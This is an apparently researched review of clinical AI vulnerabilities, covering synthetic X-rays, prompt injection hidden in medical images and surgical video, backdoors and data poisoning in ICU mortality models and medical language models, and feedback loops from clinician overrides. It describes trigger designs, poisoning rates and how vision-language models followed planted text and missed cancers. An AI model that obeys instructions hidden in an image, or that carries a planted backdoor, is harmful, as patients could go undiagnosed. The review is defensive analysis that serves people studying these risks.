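The average results of the training were discouraging. The share of altered images that the radiologists spotted rose from 46% to 49%, while the share of real ones they recognised fell from 83% to 78%. Zhou and colleagues still considered the training promising. Two of the radiologists did improve clearly at spotting alterations, and one of them lost little accuracy on real images. The test was easier than ordinary work in that the radiologists knew they were looking for fakes, but harder in that they saw single images at reduced resolution, without the patient's earlier mammograms.

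### Synthetic X-rays

The 2019 and 2021 teams had to build specialised software. General-purpose image generators can now produce a convincing X-ray without a source image, and recent studies have tested whether radiologists can tell these images from real ones.

RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports a study by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues that involved 17 radiologists from six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. The radiologists first rated the images' technical quality without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers asked whether anything seemed unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they could tell real from synthetic images 75% of the time on average. Individual scores for images made with ChatGPT ranged from 58% to 92%, and experience made no difference.

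Four general-purpose AI models scored between 57% and 85% on the same images. GPT-4o did not identify all of the false X-rays it had generated. Tordjman said that false X-rays often look too perfect, with very smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines. These signs may soon disappear, since newer generators could add the missing irregularities.

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes another study with a similar result, in which radiologists identified 75% of synthetic images and 83.4% of real ones. They did best with X-rays (91%) and worst with CT scans (70%), which is worrying for triage because hospitals use CT to look for strokes and bleeding.

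A success rate of three out of four would be of little use for checking an archive. If 10 of 10,000 images were false, a radiologist working at those rates would catch seven or eight of them and wrongly suspect about 1,660 real ones. More than 99% of the suspicions would be mistaken, and a busy department would soon stop following them up.

Unlike an altered scan, a wholly synthetic image does not show a real person's body, so it may conflict with the patient's earlier scans, medical history or build. Zhou and colleagues expected radiologists to notice such conflicts in practice. An insurer or court that receives a single X-ray of a broken wrist has much less to compare it with. Tordjman named fraudulent lawsuits among the main risks.

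### Written instructions inside an image

Vision-language models take in images and text together and answer in words, so they can describe a scan or draft a report. Unlike conventional triage networks, which do not process language, they can follow written instructions. They may also treat text in an image as part of their instructions, which is called prompt injection.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this with 18 images of confirmed cancers, including liver scans, skin photographs, pictures from inside the gut and tissue slides. They asked four models to describe each image, with and without an added instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They ran 594 attacks. The table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer.

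| Model | No added instruction | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

In attacks on GPT-4o and Reka Core, text that a person would easily overlook worked about as well as large, clear text. Clusmann and colleagues then tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of each model check the first copy's answer. Neither defence helped three of the models, but the ethical instruction cut the share of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

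Even with no attack (left-hand column), the models missed between a sixth and two fifths of the cancers, although the researchers had chosen ones that were easy to see. Hospitals should not have relied on these models to sort scans, regardless of the risk of attack.

Newer models are more accurate but still vulnerable. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on eight tasks, such as noticing bleeding or a forgotten sponge, using 100 short clips of operations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant. When misleading text stayed on screen for the whole clip, its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, and the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 65% to 24%. Text that appeared only briefly did less damage. The attacks could also create false alarms. On clips without bleeding, on-screen text reporting bleeding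 cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%.

In a small test on ten clips with bleeding, asking the models to reason step by step made Qwen 2.5-VL harder to mislead but o4-mini easier to mislead. Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are out of date.

Genuine medical images also contain text, so filtering all of it out would not be a simple solution. X-rays carry letters that mark left and right, and ultrasound images often show measurements. A model has to read these markings but ignore any text that gives it a conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally did this, and its output included a warning that the text on the screen did not match the operation.

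## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker who falsifies a lactate result or a scan has to repeat the attack for each patient, but altering the training data can change how a model scores every patient for as long as the hospital uses that model. Altering the training data is slower and less certain, because months may pass before anyone trains a model on the altered records, and the developer may discard them.

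### How records become training data

Training data for a clinical alarm come from routine care. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in their analytical paper *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, list hospitals, clinics, imaging centres, laboratories and home monitors among the sources of these data. They point out that technicians, laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators can all alter data through their normal jobs, without touching the model's code.

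An analyst later copies the records out of the live system, arranges them by hour and fills in missing values. Someone labels each patient, for example as "died" or "had sepsis". Hospitals may then combine their copies, or a research group may publish one for other developers to reuse.

| Stage | Who could change the data | Why nobody might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Nurses, technicians, laboratory staff, patients | A false entry looks like any other |
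| Copying and cleaning | Data analysts, research coordinators | Clinicians don't see this copy, and cleaning changes many values anyway |
| Labelling | Clinicians, coders, paid annotators | Honest experts also disagree about some cases |
| Sharing | Whoever hosts or passes on the data | The recipient has no originals for comparison |
| Training and reuse | An outside training company or the supplier of a ready-made model | The buyer may receive only the finished model |

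An outcome such as death is easiest to falsify in the analyst's copy of the data. Colleagues would almost certainly notice if a nurse recorded a living patient as dead, but nobody on the ward looks at the analyst's copy, where the same change affects one entry in a column. Sepsis labels are easier to alter at any stage because they do not rest on one plainly recorded event. Clinicians' responses to alerts can distort these labels even without an attacker.

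### What an accuracy test can miss

Before using a model, a hospital or developer normally tests it on records kept out of training. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early study of backdoors in image models, wrote this test as a condition. If f′ is the possibly poisoned model, V the test records and a* the lowest acceptable accuracy, the buyer accepts the model when

accuracy(f′, V) ≥ a*

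Poisoning that makes a model worse for everybody lowers the left-hand side, so this test should catch it unless someone altered the records before the developer split them into training and test sets. In that case, V contains the same errors, and the model may look better than it is.

Poisoning aimed at one group of patients is harder to see. Suppose a sepsis model finds 80% of cases, but poisoning cuts this to 40% for a group that makes up 5% of sepsis patients. Overall sensitivity becomes

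0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 78%

and a developer would probably put the missing two points down to chance. In a test set with 400 sepsis patients, the model would find 8 of the group's 20 cases instead of 16, which would stand out if anyone examined that group separately. Even then, as Abtahi and colleagues note, investigators might mistake the result for the ordinary bias that many medical models show.

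A backdoor can leave the test result unchanged for every group, because ordinary test records don't contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in networks that read handwritten digits. When they targeted single digits, the error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell. The networks misread over 99% of images containing the trigger in the way the attacker intended. A high score on ordinary records is therefore not evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

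### Two backdoors in intensive care models

Two studies have planted backdoors in models that predict whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. Both used the public MIMIC-III database and assumed an attacker who could change some training records and their outcome labels, and later alter a chosen patient's record.

Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, described what they believed was the first backdoor attack on patient records. The attacker knew nothing about the model. Random noise, the usual trigger in image studies, would have been easy to spot because it would make a patient's height change from hour to hour. The team instead used small shifts that followed each measurement's normal variation over time.

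In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used the pattern of missing measurements as the trigger. Many models receive markers for missing values and can learn a false association with them as easily as a true one.

| | Joe and colleagues, 2021 | Joe and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 21,139 patients, 17 measurements over 48 hours | The same prediction task, with 17 measurements over 48 hours |
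| Models tested | Three | Four |
| Share of training records altered | 1% to 5% | Up to 5% |
| Success rate | About 97% on average with 5% altered | 98% with 0.4% altered, for the simplest model |
| Performance on clean records | Almost unchanged | Fell by about 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Evidence that it is hard to detect | Altered records looked similar in plots and stayed statistically close to the originals | The pattern of gaps resembled those in genuine records |

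The success rate is the share of records with the trigger that received the attacker's chosen prediction. For the simplest model, the later trigger reached a 98% success rate with 0.4% of the training records poisoned, whereas the 2021 trigger needed 3%.

Both attacks could make the model predict deaths falsely or miss patients who were going to die. Missed deaths are more dangerous, but in the 2022 attack they were also easier to notice. Only 13.5% of the training patients had died, so altering 5% of all records meant relabelling more than a third of the deaths. This left the model too few genuine deaths to learn from, and its performance on clean records fell. Altering 2% of records avoided most of this loss, and the attack worked about as well.

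The 2022 team also tried to restrict the attack to patients who weighed more than 80 kg. At first it affected lighter patients too. The researchers largely confined it to the heavier group, but only by giving the attacker more control over the training data.

The evidence on detection is the weakest part of both studies. Neither tested whether clinicians, or software designed for the task, could find the altered records. In 2022 the team compared the trigger patterns with genuine patterns of gaps, and 45% of these comparisons showed more similarity than the typical pair of genuine records. Perfect imitations would have scored 50%, so each pattern looked natural on its own. But the attack repeated one pattern across many records, so a developer who checks for duplicates should easily find dozens of patients with identical gaps in all 816 hourly cells.

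Using the backdoor would also be hard, because it means changing up to 48 hours of a patient's record while colleagues are using it. The 2022 paper acknowledges that the missing-value attack is much less effective if the developer leaves out the markers. Both experiments tested a single prediction after two days, whereas a sepsis score updates with each new result. The experiments show that models built on patient records can learn a backdoor, but no one has yet tested whether someone could plant and use one in a working hospital.

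### False medical text in language models

In January 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Alber, Yang and colleagues on poisoning the training data of large language models. The team planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, and even a small amount could produce a harmful model, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from AHRQ, the US government's health care quality agency. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, reported that corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough and that standard benchmarks did not reveal the damage.

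This has little bearing on conventional alarms. A sepsis score is trained on hospital records, which an outsider can't easily add to, whereas almost anyone can publish the web text used to train language models. The percentage doesn't apply either, since 0.001% of the 21,139 patients in the mortality study would be about a fifth of one patient.

The study is more relevant to a language model that reads clinical notes, explains an alert to a nurse or itself predicts deterioration. But *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review, argues that tools which look up documents or act on their own often face a more pressing risk from instructions hidden in the text they read than from poisoned training data. These hidden instructions are similar to the written instructions that misled image models.

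### Whether a few hundred records are enough

Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 altered samples can compromise health care AI whatever the size of the training set, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. If so, collecting more data would not protect a hospital. The paper draws on 41 earlier studies, but the main experiment suggesting that the number stays fixed was on general language models.

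In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger models received proportionally more text. The team planted documents meant to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. It did not work with 100 documents.

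Souly and colleagues also further trained existing models on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples mixed with poisoned ones. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. The evidence is strong for simple backdoors in language models. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant. In one test, extra training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

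A likely explanation is that the clean text contained nothing resembling the trigger. In simplified form, training looks for a model that minimises

total error = error on n genuine records + error on m false records

If no genuine record contains the trigger, the model can learn the false association without making more errors on genuine records, however large n is. But if many genuine records contain something similar, learning the association increases the first term, and this increase grows with more genuine data. A trigger made of plausible vital signs probably resembles values in many genuine records, so a larger hospital dataset might weaken the poison's effect, though neither mortality study tested this.

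The other studies that Abtahi and colleagues cite give the claim less support than their summary table suggests:

- For radiology and pathology, the table gives 100 to 500 images and cites *BadNets*. The 2017 version tested handwritten digits and traffic signs. The digit attack still worked when 10% of the training images were poisoned, which would be about 6,000 in the standard set of 60,000.
- For clinical documentation, it cites Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, who used as few as 100 false examples. Their main test had about 5,000 training examples, so 100 was roughly 2%, and the tasks involved judging whether ordinary text was favourable or abusive. The table also cites this study for training across hospitals, which it did not test.
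- For clinical decision support, it gives 100 to 250 samples and cites *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). That study attacked general-purpose language models and described its attack as effective from a poisoning rate of 5%, which is a share and not a fixed number.

One of the cited studies is evidence against a universal number. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) agreed that percentages are a poor way to compare attacks, but found that results also depended heavily on the model, the training method and the size of the dataset. They tested several attacks on image classifiers trained from scratch. The attacks succeeded between 0.67% and 26% of the time with 500 poisoned images in one collection, and between 0% and 44% of the time with 250 in another. Their attacker had to keep each image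 looking natural and correctly labelled, which is harder than adding images with false labels.

Only the two mortality studies tested anything close to a clinical alarm, and neither is in the main reference list of the 2026 paper. Five per cent of 21,139 records is about 1,060, and 0.4% is about 85, but the true numbers were smaller because some patients were in the test set. If the 2022 study used the same patients, fewer than 100 altered records were enough for the simplest model, so 100 is not a reliable minimum. Neither study varied the amount of clean data, so the number of altered records and their share rose together, and the results cannot show whether the same 85 records would work among a million.

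The rest of the case consists of eight scenarios that Abtahi and colleagues label as hypothetical. The scenarios include a model that misses pneumonia in one group of patients, biased organ allocation, and the impostor patients mentioned earlier in connection with Karolinska Institutet. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium in five scenarios and low in three, reserving "high" for scenarios with direct support from health care studies. Their estimate that poisoning would often go undetected for 6 to 12 months is also a judgement, not a measurement. None of the scenarios involves a sepsis score or a bedside alarm.

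A large dataset does not necessarily protect a hospital, since a small share of false records can be enough to corrupt a model trained on it. But no experiment has shown that 250 records, or any other fixed number, would compromise a sepsis score.

### Training across hospitals without sharing records

Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together while each keeps its own records. Every hospital trains a copy of the model and sends the resulting parameters to a coordinator, which combines them and returns the result for another round. A common way to combine them is a weighted average:

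w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the parameters from hospital k, nₖ for the number of its records and n for the total across all hospitals.

This protects privacy, but it also prevents the coordinator from inspecting the data. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 50 hospitals with 20,000 records each, where one hospital's data includes 250 false records. These make up one record in 4,000 overall but one in 80 at that hospital. The hospital therefore has the best chance of finding them, but its own dishonest employee or compromised computer may be the source.

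In federated learning, a compromised hospital can also send parameters that did not come from honest training. The coordinator can limit the influence of unusual contributions, but Abtahi and colleagues cite studies in which attackers got past such limits. Honest hospitals differ in their patients and equipment, so an unusual contribution may come from a children's hospital rather than an attacker.

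The paper concludes that federated learning amplifies the risk of poisoning. Its main hospital example, in which one of 20 to 50 institutions causes a shared model to misclassify rare cancers, is another scenario. But federated learning also removes a danger, because one insider can't alter a central collection for every hospital at once. Each hospital can also test the shared model on its own patients, which should reveal general damage but not a backdoor. Whether the overall risk rises probably depends on how well the participating hospitals control their data compared with whoever would otherwise hold the pooled records.

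### Models that start somewhere else

Developers who build on another organisation's model, as many do in medical imaging, inherit whatever it learned, usually without seeing all of its training data. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that clinical researchers often reuse shared language models, some of which were trained on patient records.

Retraining on clean data does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues put one in a network that recognised American traffic signs, then retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network that had never had a backdoor. When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. A stronger version of the backdoor reduced accuracy to 45.1% with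 the trigger and 68.3% without it. Retraining every layer might have removed more of the backdoor, but the experiment did not test this.

A supplier, or an intruder at the supplier, could also change the finished model directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a language model's parameters was enough to insert false medical facts without degrading its performance on other biomedical tasks. The researchers checked this with 1,025 false statements. Digital fingerprints of the training data would not reveal such a change, because the data would be intact.

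An attacker can't use this route against a sepsis score that a hospital trains from scratch on its own records. Tools that triage images or use a language model to read notes are more exposed. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that one poisoned medical model could affect 50 to 200 institutions. That figure is an assumption, but a widely used model could carry the same fault into many hospitals.

They argue that building a model in-house does not remove the risk, because the hospital's own staff can still alter the data and the project may still start from an outside model. A hospital may also have fewer security specialists than a large supplier. But unlike a buyer, it can compare a suspicious training record with the patient's original chart.

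## How clinicians' responses and overrides feed back into the model

Training records can bias a model even when nobody has tampered with them. Once an alarm is in use, staff act on its alerts or override them, and either response affects what the patient's record contains. If a developer tests or retrains the model on those records, the results partly reflect the alarm's own effect.

Clinicians' responses and overrides feed back into the model in three ways. Treatment that follows an alert can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed the alert. If clinicians wrongly dismiss an alert, a sick patient can go undiagnosed, and the record then looks like a healthy patient's. Doctors who already suspect sepsis order tests and drugs, and the model uses those orders as evidence of sepsis.

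### Correct alerts that count as false

Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment and the model flags 70 of them, so its true sensitivity is 70%. Staff treat the flagged patients early, which prevents sepsis in 30 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for sepsis | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Sepsis prevented by treatment | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Recorded sepsis cases | 40 | 30 | 70 |

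Anyone who calculates sensitivity from the records gets

40 / 70 ≈ 57%

The other 30 flagged patients now look like false alerts. If the model also flagged 130 patients who were never going to develop sepsis, its actual positive predictive value is 70/200, or 35%, but the value calculated from the records is 40/200, or 20%.

More generally, let S be the true sensitivity and e the share of correctly flagged patients whose sepsis the treatment prevents. Then

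measured sensitivity = S(1 − e) / (1 − S × e)

More effective treatment makes the model appear less accurate. If treatment had prevented sepsis in all 70 flagged patients, the measured sensitivity would be zero.

In the example, e is 43%, which is probably high. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. They followed 100 consecutive alerts and concluded that 10% was the simulated rate that best matched what they saw. At that rate, a true sensitivity of 70% would appear to be 68%. Few hospitals would notice an error that small or need to worry about it.

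### Dismissed alerts that become negative labels

Researchers often label sepsis using the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. They can't extract a doctor's suspicion directly from a record by computer, so they infer it from what the doctor did. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) looked for a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics. They acknowledge that this leaves out patients whose sepsis was never treated.

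If a doctor wrongly dismisses a sepsis alert and doesn't place the orders used to identify sepsis cases, the patient is recorded as free of sepsis and the alert as false. Retraining on that record teaches the model to give similar patients lower scores. Staff are then less likely to treat the next such patient, who may also never be counted as a sepsis case. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes the same problem in medicine generally, where studies of diagnosed cases shape how doctors diagnose, so the kinds of patient doctors tend to miss can stay missing from the evidence.

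The effect on measured sensitivity depends on which patients go untreated. In the example above, ignoring the prevented cases, if ten of the 70 flagged patients never receive cultures and antibiotics, the records show 60 flagged cases out of 90, or 67%. If the ten come from the 30 unflagged patients instead, the records show 70 out of 90, or 78%, which overstates the model's sensitivity. The second error may well be more common, because no alert prompted anyone to look at those patients.

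An alert can also create a recorded case of sepsis. If it prompts cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, that patient may then meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which makes the false alert look correct. Wong and colleagues say this may have inflated the accuracy they measured, but they give two reasons for thinking the effect was small. Recorded sepsis rates did not change when the new model arrived, and the hospitals had already been using an older model in the same way. Neither reason is conclusive, because prevented and created cases could cancel out in the total, and the older model's alerts could have distorted the earlier records too.

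### Doctors' suspicion as an input

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used, is the best-studied example of the third loop. Its first version took doctors' orders, including antibiotics, as inputs. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much of its accuracy remained when they counted only scores from before doctors had acted. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. AUC again measures how well the model ranks patients, and guessing would score 0.5.

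| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order that suggested treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than guessing. That row matters most to patients, since an alert is of little use once a doctor has started treatment. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had placed a treatment order before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

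Orders don't explain the whole drop, because the record also contains less of everything else early in a stay. The median number of orders for laboratory tests and drugs was 22 at the time of the first suspicious order, against 79 when patients met the definition. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that ignored orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Scarce early data may account for more than half of the decline in Epic's AUC between the last two rows, although the models also differ in other ways.

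According to Becker's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations of the model's first version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

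The second version, released in 2022, is clearly better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they measured the model against the first order for a culture, lactate test or antibiotic.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of Boston-area hospitals, without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.89 and did not fall when they excluded scores given after the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores given after the first lactate order. The model may still depend partly on a doctor's decision to order lactate, or the patients may be harder to assess before that point.

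A model that depends on orders could become less useful as staff come to rely on it. If a nurse waits for the alert before calling a doctor, the order that would have raised the score arrives later, which delays the alert. None of these evaluations tested for this effect.

### What retraining does

All three loops affect how accurate a model appears. Retraining goes further, because the distorted labels then change the model itself.

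In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a feedback loop in which a model wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die, the doctor believes the prediction and switches to palliative care, and the patient dies. The next version of the model is then trained on a death that the first version helped to cause. The team used data from about 31,000 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. They changed a survivor's label to "died" whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it.

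The model initially predicted death for 20% of survivors. When doctors always trusted it, that share grew with each update, but the AUC of a simple model barely changed. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, and the feedback loop raised scores generally without changing the ranking much. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

Contrary to the usual advice to keep models up to date, a model left as it was in 1997 did better in the simulation than a regularly updated one when the feedback loop was included, though the updated model did better without the loop. Retraining on only the latest year of data, which earlier research had recommended for keeping up with changes, was one of the worst options. Doctors who trusted the model only some of the time slowed the damage considerably.

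In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), the same researchers looked for ways to limit it. They kept this problem separate from that of prevented outcomes, because there the model was right and the label is misleading, whereas here the model was wrong and the label agrees with it. If y is the outcome the patient would have had (1 for death), the recorded outcome is

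ŷ = 1 if y = 1, or if the model wrongly predicts death and the error takes hold
ŷ = 0 otherwise

Simpler models deteriorated less because flexible ones learned the false labels more closely. Deterioration also depended on the cutoff. The cutoff that scored best at launch, on a common measure that balances missed cases against false alerts, gave a false-positive rate of 19%. One that scored slightly lower gave a rate of 9%, and the model deteriorated less over the years.

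One result supports letting clinicians disagree with a model. Researchers compared a model with a 20% error rate, where people corrected a random half of the errors, with a model whose stricter cutoff gave it a 10% error rate. About the same number of errors reached the training data at first, but the model with human correction deteriorated less.

Most of these experiments assume that every false prediction of death comes true, which Adam and colleagues describe as a worst case. For a sepsis alert, the nearest equivalent is a false alert that prompts clinicians to give antibiotics, so the patient is recorded as having sepsis. This harms the patient much less, but it could increase the number of false alerts in the same way.

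### How large the damage is

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) used records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems to simulate the first loop, in which correct alerts prevent the outcome. In one experiment, a model predicted death after admission to intensive care, and treatment saved 5% of the patients it correctly flagged. After one round of retraining, its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the cutoff reset each time to keep sensitivity at 90%, specificity fell from 44% to 27%, so the share of survivors with a false alert rose from 56% to 73%.

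In the published version of the study, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after retraining, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023).

These losses are surprisingly large for such a small treatment effect, and prevented deaths may not be the only cause. The simulation also assumed that staff neglected some patients whom the model rated as safe, so it changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive. If one patient in ten dies and specificity is about 50%, treatment removes between four and five deaths per 1,000 patients from the record, and neglect adds about the same number. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining also did damage with little or no neglect, but the figures above include the effect of neglect.

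Colacci and colleagues found much less damage when they simulated retraining for CHARTwatch. At their 10% rate, each retraining lowered AUC by less than two percentage points, but the declines accumulated. Their estimate deserves more weight for that hospital because they based the rate on real alerts and real clinicians. But it comes from a conference poster about a single model, and a hospital with a more effective alarm could see larger declines.

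The evidence therefore justifies caution about retraining, but it isn't enough to estimate the harm in general. In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* noted that nobody had observed such feedback loops in health care, although researchers had seen them in predictive policing. Later studies have mostly shown what would happen under stated assumptions.

Replacing a model is risky for the same reason. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, by Liley, Emerson and colleagues, shows that a new score can be miscalibrated when an older one was already guiding treatment. Suppose the old score led staff to treat a group of patients early, and few of them developed sepsis as a result. A new model trained on those records would rate the group as low risk. If staff then relied on the new score and stopped treating such patients early,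 more of them would develop sepsis.

### Several models in one hospital

One model can also spoil the data for another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicted kidney injury and then trained a separate model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When the first model's alerts prevented half of the kidney injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths were no longer in the training data, and the second model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%. The second model's developer might never learn why, because the records would not show that a kidney alert had saved those patients.

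Models that run at the same time interfere with each other more directly. If a doctor gives fluids because of a kidney alert, the patient's condition changes, and a prediction of death made an hour earlier is out of date. Vaid and colleagues simulated 23,053 predictions. When staff acted on 10% of the correct ones, 118 kidney predictions and 141 death predictions became out of date, compared with 5,841 and 6,962 when staff acted on 75%. They recommend recalculating every score after a change in treatment and warn against delivering scores in batches every few hours.

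### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Adam and colleagues connect their 2022 experiments to a general theory called performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. A prediction is performative if it can influence the outcome it predicts. For example, a sepsis alert can affect who develops sepsis.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that a hospital produces while using that model. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

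θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on data from D(θₜ)

In ordinary machine learning, D stays the same whichever model is in use, but here each new model changes the data used to train the next one. The process may still settle, which happens when retraining on D(θ) gives back the same θ.

A model can be stable without being good. If a model predicts death for a group of treatable patients, doctors always believe it, and the patients die without treatment, its predictions for that group are perfectly accurate and retraining would never correct them. Vaid and colleagues' simulated models also settled after two or three rounds of retraining, but they performed worse than before.

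This makes monitoring difficult. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2026 that changes in clinicians' behaviour after a model's launch are a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham avoids feedback loops because nobody can act on a score they don't see. For the same reason, as Adam and colleagues point out, it cannot show how a model's errors will grow once people act on them.

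### Overrides, fatigue and deference

The size of every feedback loop depends on how often staff follow the alerts. Colacci and colleagues surveyed clinicians about the 100 CHARTwatch alerts. In 36 cases they had expected the patient to deteriorate, in 30 they agreed with the alert, and in 34 they disagreed. Disagreeing with an alert is not quite the same as overriding it, and the clinicians may have been right in some of the 34 cases. But agreement was associated with later clinical action, so the responses appear to have affected care.

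Many overrides are reasonable given how often alerts are wrong. With the second Epic model set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. If one alert in 25 were correct, a nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be right 96% of the time. Counted by hospital visit, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about 60% would sensibly balance alert fatigue and better decisions. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but it can't make the remaining ones more accurate.

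Fewer alerts may regain some of clinicians' attention. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* quotes a chief medical officer at MemorialCare, a health system that uses the sepsis tool the FDA cleared in 2026. He reported significantly fewer alerts, 90% adoption in the emergency department and a 3.6% absolute fall in mortality when clinicians engaged with a flag. These are a customer's own figures, and the mortality figure is particularly hard to interpret because clinicians may engage more with patients they can still help.

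The opposite error is automation bias, deferring to a machine when one's own judgement is better. The FDA mentions it in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the agency supports the concern with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, has some interest in making the evidence look thin, but one old article from another field is weak support. Adam and colleagues' simulations provide no evidence of the bias, because they assume a level of trust instead of measuring it. Clinicians at the Toronto hospital disagreed with a third of the alerts, so they, at least, were not simply deferring.

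### How an attacker might benefit

An attacker who floods a ward with false alerts could cause staff to miss correct ones. Where most alerts are already false, staff who are used to dismissing them would also be less likely to suspect an attack. Staff who trust every alert are instead more likely to give unnecessary treatment when someone has falsified the data.

This remains an inference, because the feedback simulations described here have no attacker and none of the attack studies in earlier sections measured how nurses or doctors responded to a run of false alerts. The ordinary harm from alert fatigue is a better reason to reduce false alerts than the possibility that someone will exploit it.

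Dismissed alerts could also provide cover for deliberate poisoning, because either can leave sick patients with negative labels.

### Locked models

The simplest way to stop feedback loops from changing a model is never to retrain it. But a locked model cannot keep evolving as new data arrive, which Hatherley and Sparrow, two philosophers who study medical AI, discuss as "continual learning".

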